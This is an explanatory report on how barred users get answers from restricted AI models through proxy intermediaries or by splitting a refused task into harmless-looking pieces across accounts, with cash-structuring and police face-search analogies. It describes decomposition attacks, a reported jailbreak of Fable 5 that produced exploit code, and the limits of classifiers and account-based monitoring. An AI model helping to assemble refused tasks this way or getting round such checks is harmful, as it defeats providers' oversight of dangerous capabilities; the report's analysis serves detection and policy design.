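# Split and proxy requests for restricted AI systems, and how they are detected

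## Restricted AI systems and how access to them is decided

A restricted AI system is one that only certain people, organisations or places may use, or that may be used only for certain purposes. Some developers hold back models that are good at breaking into computer networks. Some close their products to customers in particular countries, and some search tools are only for the police. Someone whose use is barred may still want the system's answers. They can get an approved user to ask for them (a proxy request), or cut the task into pieces that each look harmless and send them through several accounts or offices (a split request). Whether either works depends on what the provider can and does check before it answers.

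### Four kinds of restricted system

The best-known current scheme is Project Glasswing. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, started it in April 2026 by giving Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other companies access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time to repair critical software before similar models were released to the public or reached attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

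The same month, Anthropic released the successor in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public and restricted Mythos 5, which has fewer, to Glasswing partners.

By June 2026, OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted cyber access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Late that month, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). OpenAI did not want this kind of government selection to become the long-term default (Gold,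 *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Through selective access, AI companies now help decide which defenders have the best tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

Ordinary commercial models have cruder restrictions. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in which owners from excluded countries hold a majority stake. Nobody can tell who owns a company from the questions its staff type.

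Developers also keep some versions of their models for internal use. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes alongside its models, describe tests on "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. For internal versions like these, the developer is mostly deciding which of its own employees get access.

Access to police search systems depends on the user's official position. Clearview AI, a US company, matches a photograph of a face against billions of images from the web. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union bars it from offering that database to most private businesses, but police forces can buy access for their officers.

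### One request, step by step

Suppose a small penetration testing firm, which attacks clients' computer systems with their permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, wants to use a Mythos model for its work. It has to go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October. The firm needs Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks and writing exploits. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Specialized Access covers testing systems like power grids and interbank transfers.

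An owner or administrator of the firm's account fills in one application for the whole organisation. The form records which account will use the model, what the team does and how it plans to use Claude. Anthropic's reviewers see the form, and the firm can download a copy. Approval applies only to that account's organisation, not to any others the firm may own.

The identity check comes next. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must have a government photo ID ready and may also need to take a live selfie. A firm without an industry accreditation must also show that its registration is at least a year old, that two of its testers hold recognised certificates, and that it has done real work in the past twelve months, with evidence such as a redacted test report. Some other requirements rest on the firm's own statement that it runs background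 checks and controls its own devices.

The firm's purpose is harder to check because there is no registration number to look up. By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. This firm works for clients, so it needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished, reviewed results. The firm must explain how the service runs and who operates the model, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic's list of things to prepare does not include the clients' names.

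Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing reviews. If it grants the tier, an administrator at the firm switches it on for chosen workspaces or roles. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people, all from the team named in the application. Anthropic and the firm can both see this record.

From then on, the firm's use leaves an access log, a record of who used the system, when, and for what stated reason. The customer and the provider each have one. The customer's administrators can pull audit logs for their whole organisation, as Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* describes. Security teams on the Enterprise plan can also read their colleagues' chats and uploaded files, according to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026). The programme requires Anthropic, as the provider, to retain data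 unless the customer has an exemption. The firm knows which client each job was for, but Anthropic presumably knows this only if somebody typed it in.

Smaller AI models called classifiers also monitor use live, scoring each exchange for signs of harmful cyber work, and can block the answer. They are less strict for the approved tier but still block some legitimate requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepts a high false-positive rate (the share of legitimate requests that a control wrongly flags or blocks). It sets the classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. By default, the programme also requires that people can review the automatic flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this, and for now only customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

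The last step is the access audit, a later review of logs and approvals against the rules. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw a firm's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. In a police force or a ministry, an oversight body outside the user's chain of command may do the audit. An audit can examine only records that were made and kept. For Fable 5, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data.

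### The rule is about a principal, the check is about an account

Suppose one of the firm's clients is a company that Anthropic would have turned away. The firm is real, its testers are certified, and the request looks like any other penetration test, so it passes. But the firm is only the intermediary. The client is the principal, the person or organisation for whose benefit somebody makes the request, and the restriction exists because of principals and what they intend. Anthropic can check only an account and the text of a request.

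An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists "who the work is ultimately for" among the reasons for refusing an organisation, along with the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels access to it. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The managed-service rules also reduce the risk of misuse, because a client who gets a findings report has less to misuse than a client who can prompt the model. But Anthropic makes these judgements about the intermediary before most of the requests exist.

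### The Commerce order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce sent the company a letter ordering it to restrict access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees.

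The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce can use one to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad. Chip makers know who their buyers are, but this letter covered most of the world's population.

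The order also covered far more people than the regulation behind it. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce had cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation depended on whom a user was acting for and for what purpose. The order instead applied by nationality, which Anthropic had to work out from account information.

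The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An account typically comes with an email address and a payment method, and an internet connection reveals a rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Anthropic could not use them to tell a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague at the next desk. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that Anthropic would have had to verify who its end users were even to serve customers inside the United States. With months to prepare, the company could have required passports, but that would have been a huge undertaking for a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A passport also shows only who opened an account, which is less than the order required.

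So Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. As a control, this had a false-positive rate of 100 per cent, because it blocked every American citizen even though the order still allowed them to use the models. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older Preview version, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, who include many people born abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such a ban locks out most of the engineers at US labs because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born, but that figure does not establish how many the order excluded.

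The two sides never agreed on how serious the trigger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

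Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that these were around 100 US organisations. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity to it. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though Anthropic concedes that it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

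Nobody found a way to check nationality. Mythos 5 instead relied on a list of named organisations, and Fable 5 on closer inspection of requests. The legal question also remained open. A user of a remote model never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that an answer sent over the internet counts as a "release" of technology.

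### Access since the order

Anthropic has since widened access, first by type of output and then by type of applicant. In August it let business customers use the model to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model, because Anthropic reasoned that the riskiest behaviour occurs with direct access. Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review every new applicant together. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 under the same programme on 9 November.

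The newest rules tie each account more closely to the people behind it. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method and bans long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Anyone who holds a key can use it, so banning long-lived keys removes one easy way for access to spread beyond the approved group.

It does less about the customers of companies that have access. Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, and its chief executive wrote the next day that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". The Tech Portal noted that the company's statement does not include its access tier or who has access. The programme allows work for customers once Anthropic has approved the service, the company describes its rollout as subject to the access conditions, and there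 is no sign of a breach. Still, Data Ingenious holds the account on which work is done on behalf of its customers.

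## What makes a request split or proxied

The penetration testing firm with the barred client is making a proxy request, in which an eligible intermediary asks on behalf of a principal whom the provider would refuse. The request wouldn't count as a proxy request if Anthropic would have accepted the client, since the firm would then be doing ordinary consulting work, or if Anthropic would have refused the firm too, since the ordinary check on the firm would then be enough. Nobody has to lie for a request to count, and the firm may not know who owns its client.

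A split request is one need divided into several requests, each of which passes a check that the whole would fail. The check might be a classifier for dangerous content, or a rule that spending above a certain sum needs a director's signature. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study the malicious version and set three conditions for it. First, the service must refuse the task when somebody asks for it outright. Second, the attacker's own model must be unable to finish the job alone, because otherwise the restricted system contributes nothing. Third, the task must break into two or more requests that a filter should allow individually, with no single answer enough to complete it. Any piece that should be refused on its own is left to the ordinary filter.

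The two patterns can combine. Suppose a company barred from access because of its ownership wants a tool that Anthropic wouldn't supply even to an approved firm. It hires three approved firms and gives each a third of the specification. Each firm makes a proxy request, and together they make a split one, though none of them knows the others exist. In principle, this is easier to stop than a plain split. When an eligible customer splits a task, each piece is allowed on its own, so a reviewer has to recognize what the pieces add up to. The barred company isn't allowed any of the pieces, so a reviewer who identifies it as the client at any of the three firms has grounds to refuse without knowing about the other two.

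### Linkable groups and access coalitions

A provider has to know which pieces belong together before it can add them up. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping them. A linkable group is the set of requests that a provider can tell come from the same source, based on accounts, timing, routing and similar records. An access coalition is everyone who pools the answers, whether or not the provider can link their requests. In their model, a coalition keeps all its answers in one shared store, and a blocked request adds nothing to it.

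One coalition can span several linkable groups, or one linkable group can contain several coalitions. Three unconnected accounts are three linkable groups but one coalition if they belong to one person, or to three friends who swap answers. Treating those accounts as unrelated lets an attack through. Forty students on one university account are one linkable group but forty coalitions, because no student sees another's answers. Their unrelated coursework may look like parts of one project to the provider, which blocks honest work if it treats them as one person.

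Providers work with linkable groups because they can't see coalitions form. But the harm depends on the coalition, and Sun and colleagues base their theorem about the limits of monitoring on the difference between the two.

### The tracker

Computer scientists studied the simplest case of splitting in the 1970s, using payrolls as an example. Suppose a database gives the total pay of any group of five or more people but refuses smaller groups, so that nobody can look up a colleague's salary. An office has nine men and one woman. Someone asks for the total pay of all ten and gets 620,000, then asks for the total pay of the nine men and gets 550,000. Both requests meet the five-person minimum, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's salary, 70,000.

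*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very large groups, as well as very small ones, still fails to protect individual records. In its example, an invented college's database covers twelve people and answers questions only about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database refuses a direct question about her salary. But it will answer that the five women together earn $90,000 and that the four who aren't computer science professors together earn $75,000, so Dodd must earn $15,000. The question about the four women is the tracker, a permitted question that helps someone work out the answer to a forbidden one.

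That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. It can be any group of between 2k and n − 2k people, where n is the number of records and k is the size of the smallest permitted group. At the college, n is 12 and k is 2, so the seven men qualify. The questioner asks for the total pay of the men plus Dodd ($119,000), then for the total pay of everyone who isn't a man, plus Dodd ($90,000). Together, these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the full payroll of $194,000, which is the men's total plus the women's, again leaves Dodd's $15,000.

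Denning and colleagues found that almost every database has a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. They concluded that very severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

Suppose two colleagues each ask one question about the office of ten. One asks for everyone's total pay, and the other asks for the men's total. Neither learns anything improper until they share their answers. A database that tracked each user's questions separately would catch one person asking both but miss this pair, who are two linkable groups but one coalition. If it tracked questions across all users instead, the first person to ask for the full total would block everyone else from getting the men's total, including an honest analyst who had never met that person. Access controls at the time didn't even track each user's questions. Dobkin, Jones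 and Lipton's *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized sophisticated ones for taking no account of what information a system had already given out.

In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls from flow and inference controls. Access controls govern who may enter a system and what they may read there. Flow controls govern where the data can go next, and inference controls are meant to stop people deducing secrets from a series of permitted answers. By analogy, a proxy request is a problem of flow and a split request is a problem of inference. An identity check at sign-up is an access control, so it handles both badly.

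### What the two patterns are not

A thief who logs in with a stolen password isn't making a proxy request, because the account holder hasn't asked for anything and would usually want to know about the theft. The phishing-resistant logins that Anthropic requires from December 2026 work against thieves, but not against an account holder who logs in properly and types somebody else's question.

A jailbreak is one request worded to defeat a refusal. The answer is something the model should have withheld, so a better filter could catch the jailbreak by reading that one exchange. Sun and colleagues point out that in a split request, no individual answer need be prohibited. Some attackers spread a jailbreak over a long conversation, which closely resembles splitting, but they still want an answer the model should withhold.

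Lawful delegation is probably far more common than any of this. Lawyers, secretaries and IT contractors ask for other people all the time, and Anthropic's managed-service approval exists for some of them. US banking regulators dealt with delegation long before AI companies did, because a bank that takes in a large sum of cash must report whose it is. The regulation used to refer to the person "for whose or which account" a transaction took place, and two US courts held that the person at the counter didn't have to name anybody else. The Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines “Structuring”* (1989) reprints the Treasury's correction, which changed the phrase to "on whose behalf" to distinguish the principal from the account.

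Delegation differs from a proxy request in that the principal is eligible. Naming the principal makes delegation easy to check, but a secretary who forgets to mention an eligible boss has not helped anyone get past a check they would have failed, though the omission may have broken a rule about forms.

A proxy request most closely resembles the confused deputy, a problem named by Hardy in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file, using a permission the user didn't have, and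 the billing records were lost.

Hardy traced the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had both its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not keep them apart. Tricking a deputy means getting it to use its own authority when it should use the requester's. Unlike the compiler, a firm that makes a proxy request knows it is asking for somebody else, even if it is wrong about who that is. Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to the request, so that a user who names a file must also hand over the right to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of a system free from such attacks.

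### Two tests from the rules on cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. That threshold was still in force in September 2026, though the Treasury was working on raising it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Until March 2027, some money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). A customer who wants to avoid the report can pay in several smaller sums, and US law deals with this in two ways.

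One test is based on effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* section, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and add up to more than $10,000 received or paid out during one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count toward the total. The customer's reasons make no difference, so two such deposits of $6,000 on the same day lead to a report even if the customer wasn't trying to avoid one.

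FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling by the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, applies the test to a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, so it had to file the report.

The other test is intent. The offence in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only to people who act to evade the report, but it covers much more conduct than the aggregation rule. According to the regulation reprinted in QuickCEN's *Structure (structuring)*, a person can commit it alone or with others, at several banks and over many days, without passing $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Helping someone do it for that purpose is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in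 aggravated cases.

In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* recounts, so it is now enough to prove that the defendant structured transactions to avoid a report.

For AI access, the effect test is the better way to decide which requests to judge together and whom to attribute them to. Providers restrict a system because of what its answers let people do, and someone who assembles a forbidden tool by accident can use it just as well as someone who meant to. Intent should matter when a provider or a court decides whether to punish anyone. The cash rules make roughly the same distinction, since they use the effect test to decide when a form is required and the intent test for offenses that can carry a prison sentence.

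### Hard cases

Two departments of one ministry might each need help from a restricted model, for separate and real reasons, and receive answers that together amount to something the provider would have refused as a single request. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) covers a similar case in banking, where two companies have the same owner. The bank presumes that the companies are separate, but it can drop that presumption if, for example, they have the same staff and address or keep paying each other's bills. It then treats $6,000 for one company and $5,000 for the other as a single $11,000 deposit.

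A reviewer would check whether the departments share a team or files, or whether one manager drafts both requests. If the departments do pool their answers, the reviewer should look at the requests together but clear the people involved, because there were two separate needs and nobody was trying to evade a restriction. Auditors face the same distinction when they look for purchases that an office has split to stay under an approval limit. The ministry may still hold a combination of answers that nobody approved, and somebody should probably decide who gets to see it.

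A consultant with an ineligible client is an easier case. The Treasury's 1989 examples include a Mr Evans, a partner in a law firm, who acts for different principals on consecutive days. He first pays the firm's fees into its operating account, and the bank names the firm as the party he is acting for. The next day he pays money into the trust accounts of three clients, and the bank has to name the clients because the money is theirs.

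A consultant who uses a model to improve her own tools is making the request for herself. When she runs a client's code through it, she is making the request for the client, and under the effect test the provider should refuse whatever she knew, though her knowledge matters for blame. If a bank suspects something and deliberately avoids asking, the Treasury treats it as if it had known, and the same reasoning would apply to a consultant who never asks who owns her clients because she fears the answer. Neither test covers advice she gives years later using what she learned from a model, and it's hard to see how a workable rule could.

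The effect test works poorly when a reseller serves both eligible and ineligible customers through a single account. The provider treats all their requests as one linkable group, so the total doesn't reflect any one customer's requests. When a courier brings in cash for several people, the Treasury has the bank list each of them on its report. A provider could similarly require the reseller to label every request with the customer behind it. But the Treasury also lets a bank rely on what the person at the counter says unless the bank knows better, and a dishonest reseller could exploit a similar rule by labeling requests falsely. The intent test is also hard to apply, because the reseller may care only about the money. The question to investigate is then whether the reseller deliberately avoided learning who its customers were.

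An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by making its own calls to models and other tools. It may send a request under its operator's key without naming the user it is acting for. Banks have long handled a similar case with night deposit boxes, where they receive cash without seeing who left it. The form for reporting cash has a checkbox for these deposits, and the bank fills in whatever else it can. US law lets the bank either accept or refuse the money.

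If eligibility for a restricted model depends on who a request is for, and the provider doesn't know who that is, it has no grounds for approving the request. Testing for intent doesn't help much, since agents routinely break large jobs into small requests without anybody trying to evade anything. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions using its operator's permissions is also in much the same position as the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". Hardy's remedy works here too. The user's own permission is sent with the request, and the request fails if the user has none.

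In the last case, the intermediary volunteers. An approved analyst hears that a friend at a barred organisation is stuck on a problem, puts it to the model and sends the friend the answer. Nobody formally requested this, so it is unclear whether it counts as a proxy request. The same question came up over a face recognition search involving a San Francisco police bulletin.

The cash rules don't help much here, because acting "on behalf of" somebody suggests that they asked, and the friend didn't. But the analyst asked for the friend's benefit, which is enough to make the friend the principal. The provider would have refused the friend, so this is a proxy request. Whether the friend did anything wrong is a separate question. Somebody who receives one unexpected answer is just lucky, but an organisation that keeps circulating its problems to approved users and accepting their answers has an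 arrangement with them, even if it doesn't call it one.

### Where each test goes wrong

The best objection to the effect test is that answers can't be added up the way money can. Adding $6,000 to $5,000 gives $11,000, but there is no agreed way to total an explanation of a file format and a short networking function, and both are part of many harmless projects. Sun and colleagues broke 91 tasks that models refuse into 365 pieces of functionality and assembled 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A provider that counts requests for such pieces will often include requests from honest people.

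Their model also offers the start of a reply. Each coalition has a ledger of the pieces it has received, and a task is complete when the ledger contains every piece the task needs. A provider could therefore add up the pieces, but only for coalitions it can see and for dangerous tasks whose parts somebody has listed in advance.

The harm from a wrong total also depends on what the provider does with it. A bank that adds up two innocent deposits files a form, and the customer keeps the money in the account. An AI provider could likewise send a suspicious total to a human reviewer instead of blocking the customer. But a reviewer can't take back an answer that has already gone out. For the most harmful tasks, a provider would have to hold back the final piece until someone has reviewed the request, and some honest users would have to wait.

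The intent test has a worse record in practice. Investigators can't observe a purpose, so they are tempted to infer it from the pattern of activity. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the US tax agency, examined how the agency had seized money under the structuring law. The money came from a legal source in 91 per cent of the 278 investigations where its source could be established. The owners ran businesses such as jewellery shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents had generally relied on the pattern of deposits to justify a seizure, without first asking the owner for an explanation.

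Structuring is a crime even with honestly earned money, and some of these owners may well have meant to avoid the report, so the 91 per cent is not an error rate. The more damaging finding is that owners gave reasonable explanations in 54 cases, and in most of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had checked them. The explanations included business needs, insurance requirements and personal safety, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits may be trying to avoid the report, or may just not want to carry much cash down the street.

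The reply is that the IRS failed to investigate intent, and that investigators can do better. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing structuring cases over legally earned money except in exceptional circumstances, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. An AI provider can look for evidence outside the pattern, such as a false company name or a message telling a colleague to use another account. It can also write to the customer and ask what the requests were for before it acts, whereas IRS agents mostly questioned owners after taking their money.

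## Face recognition searches run by one agency for another

Proxy requests by police are better documented than most. When a detective asks another force to run a photograph through software that his own force may not use, the emails can become public through a records request or a criminal trial, whereas the evidence stays in private inboxes if a barred company gets an approved firm to query an AI model for it. Disclosures in four American cities show how officers got the searches and what happened afterwards.

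### Austin

In June 2020, as part of a package of police reforms, Austin's city council passed a resolution barring city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it. The city manager can approve exceptions when there is an imminent threat or danger.

MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, obtained emails showing how Austin officers got around the ban. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had access to Clearview AI's face search. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times asking for a face search. At least seven more times, Leander sent results, though it isn't clear that anyone had asked for them. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and a detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said Austin's robbery unit had recommended him. Some of these searches seem to have found the person the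 police wanted. One Austin officer replied, "That's him!", and the man in the pictures was later charged with aggravated assault.

The Austin detective was the principal and the Leander officer was the intermediary. Clearview received the searches from an approved customer using its own account. Clearview forbids police customers from sharing access outside their agency. In 2023 it also told them it would restrict a feature for exporting results, but the Leander officer appears to have kept pasting the pictures into emails.

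Austin's police department said nobody had authorised the searches and that it would review them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that the city told a local television station it had been unaware of the complaint and that investigations were under way.

Austin police also had access to other technology through neighbouring cities. Austin gave up its 40 licence-plate cameras in 2025, but in early 2026 the local radio station KUT found that police were still getting data from cameras in nearby cities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Austin residents thought the police stopped using Flock cameras. They were wrong*, the council says that a new surveillance measure, the TRUST Act, will deal with this. A draft that the City of Austin (2026) published in February lists face recognition among the technologies it covers. By May the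 council could move towards approving plate readers again under new surveillance rules, and the mayor was in favour, according to Axios' *Austin mayor backs license plate readers after shootings* (2026).

### San Francisco

In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban face recognition. Its police have since admitted to five outside requests, none of which produced a match. In 2020 and 2021, two officers asked a fusion centre, an office where law enforcement agencies pool information, to help identify suspects in robberies, an assault and a stabbing. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing suspect.

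These cases came to light because the department must report each year to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, on how it has used surveillance technology. The department listed all five in 2023, and a watchdog group called Secure Justice passed the report to MacMillan. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had broken the ordinance and that the department hadn't authorised them. Internal investigators had examined every case. The spokesman wouldn't say whether anyone had been disciplined, and the city imposed no penalty on the department.

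When Secure Justice sued in 2024, the police had already admitted to six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The suit alleges 42 violations, but 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* indicates that this figure includes failures to give required notices, so not all 42 were searches.

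A sixth search, of a different kind, had already caused trouble in September 2020, though it isn't clear whether this was the sixth breach that the police admitted. The police had sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun, asking for help finding him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre, ran the picture through its software and sent back a match. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained* reports that the police said they hadn't asked for a face search, and that the district attorney, Chesa Boudin, refused to rely on the result. The police also said that several officers had recognised the man before the match arrived.

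This was a proxy request even if nobody in San Francisco wanted one, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone meant to evade the ban. Boudin later claimed that the police commonly sent out such bulletins to get searches they could deny having requested. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup for its article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* that his staff run a face search whenever they get an identification request. A police department that knows this is in effect asking for a search when it sends the centre a photograph.

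San Francisco voters loosened the rules on police surveillance in March 2024. SFist says the measure allows police drones with face recognition. The general ban on face recognition is still in the city's Administrative Code, though 48 Hills reports an effort to weaken the related surveillance law.

### New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) may normally use face recognition only to compare a picture with its own arrest and parole photographs. Searching more widely requires approval from the department's leadership. In spring 2024, detectives were looking for a pro-Palestinian protester at Columbia University whom they suspected of throwing an object at a student. Their own software found no match, so they posted his picture online.

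Judge Valentina Morales described what happened next in her decision in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A* (2025). On 3 June a city fire marshal emailed an NYPD detective to say that he had run the picture "through our facial", meaning the fire department's Clearview account. The search had matched it to a boy in photographs of a 2022 high-school graduation. The detective replied that he was watching the graduation. The marshal then offered to get the suspect's driving-licence photograph, which the police couldn't have obtained without a court's permission. A minute later the detective sent a name, a date of birth and a licence number, and four minutes later the marshal replied "Bingo". The police altered the length of the neck in the licence photograph and put it in a photo line-up, from which the complainant picked the defendant.

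The detective got a search of the web and a protected photograph through the marshal, neither of which he could get himself. It's unclear who had the idea. Prosecutors said at one point that the marshal had seen a wanted flyer and at another that he had seen an internal police alert. The emails mention an earlier phone call but don't show who made it. Morales thought they suggested that the NYPD might have asked for help. She didn't need to settle this, because the marshal had acted as a law enforcement officer and the detective had gone along with steps that clearly broke NYPD policy.

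The judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had failed to hand over evidence in time, including the fire department's records, and had used 187 days when the law allowed 183. The search was not the reason, and prosecutors could have relied on it without losing the case on this ground if they had disclosed everything promptly.

The decision confirms one outside search. Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the defendant's lawyers to the NYPD's inspector general, asks for an investigation into whether there were more. It also describes similar cases inside the NYPD, in which the face recognition section found no match and a unit in the Intelligence Division then found one. Legal Aid doesn't know whether that unit searches other photographs or just edits the picture, but says that one of its matches led to the arrest of an innocent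 man. Legal Aid is also suing the fire department for its records, as it announced in *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*.

The NYPD revised its policy in February 2026. Previously, any one of three senior officials could approve a search outside the department's own photographs. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) now lists the three officials with "and", which seems to require approval from all of them. The policy also requires the NYPD to document any search it runs for another agency, but it has no matching rule for searches the NYPD asks others to run, which Legal Aid had complained about.

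### New Orleans

A New Orleans ordinance lets police ask another agency to run a face recognition search. Since 2022, police have been able to use the technology to investigate violent crimes and missing-person cases, but not as a general tool for tracking people in public. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the approved procedure. An investigator first tries every other way of identifying the suspect, then asks a supervisor, who sends the photograph to a state fusion centre. Several analysts there must agree on a match before the police receive it.

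Officers had a faster option in Project NOLA, a private charity run by a former police officer, which has a network of more than 5,000 cameras in the city. From 2023 it helped the police with homicides and robberies, and its software sent alerts to officers' phones with the name and location of a possible match. The charity had no contract with the city, and officers didn't have to submit a request that a supervisor could refuse, because the system ran continuously. Project NOLA's director said that the police couldn't add anyone to its watch list or take anyone off. If so, the alerts resembled the San Francisco match in that nobody requested them, but they were sent repeatedly.

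The Washington Post began asking for records in February 2025. In April the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in one district after a captain recognised they might be a problem, and the pause became citywide a few weeks later. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, says that the system had played a part in dozens of arrests and that nobody told the people arrested.

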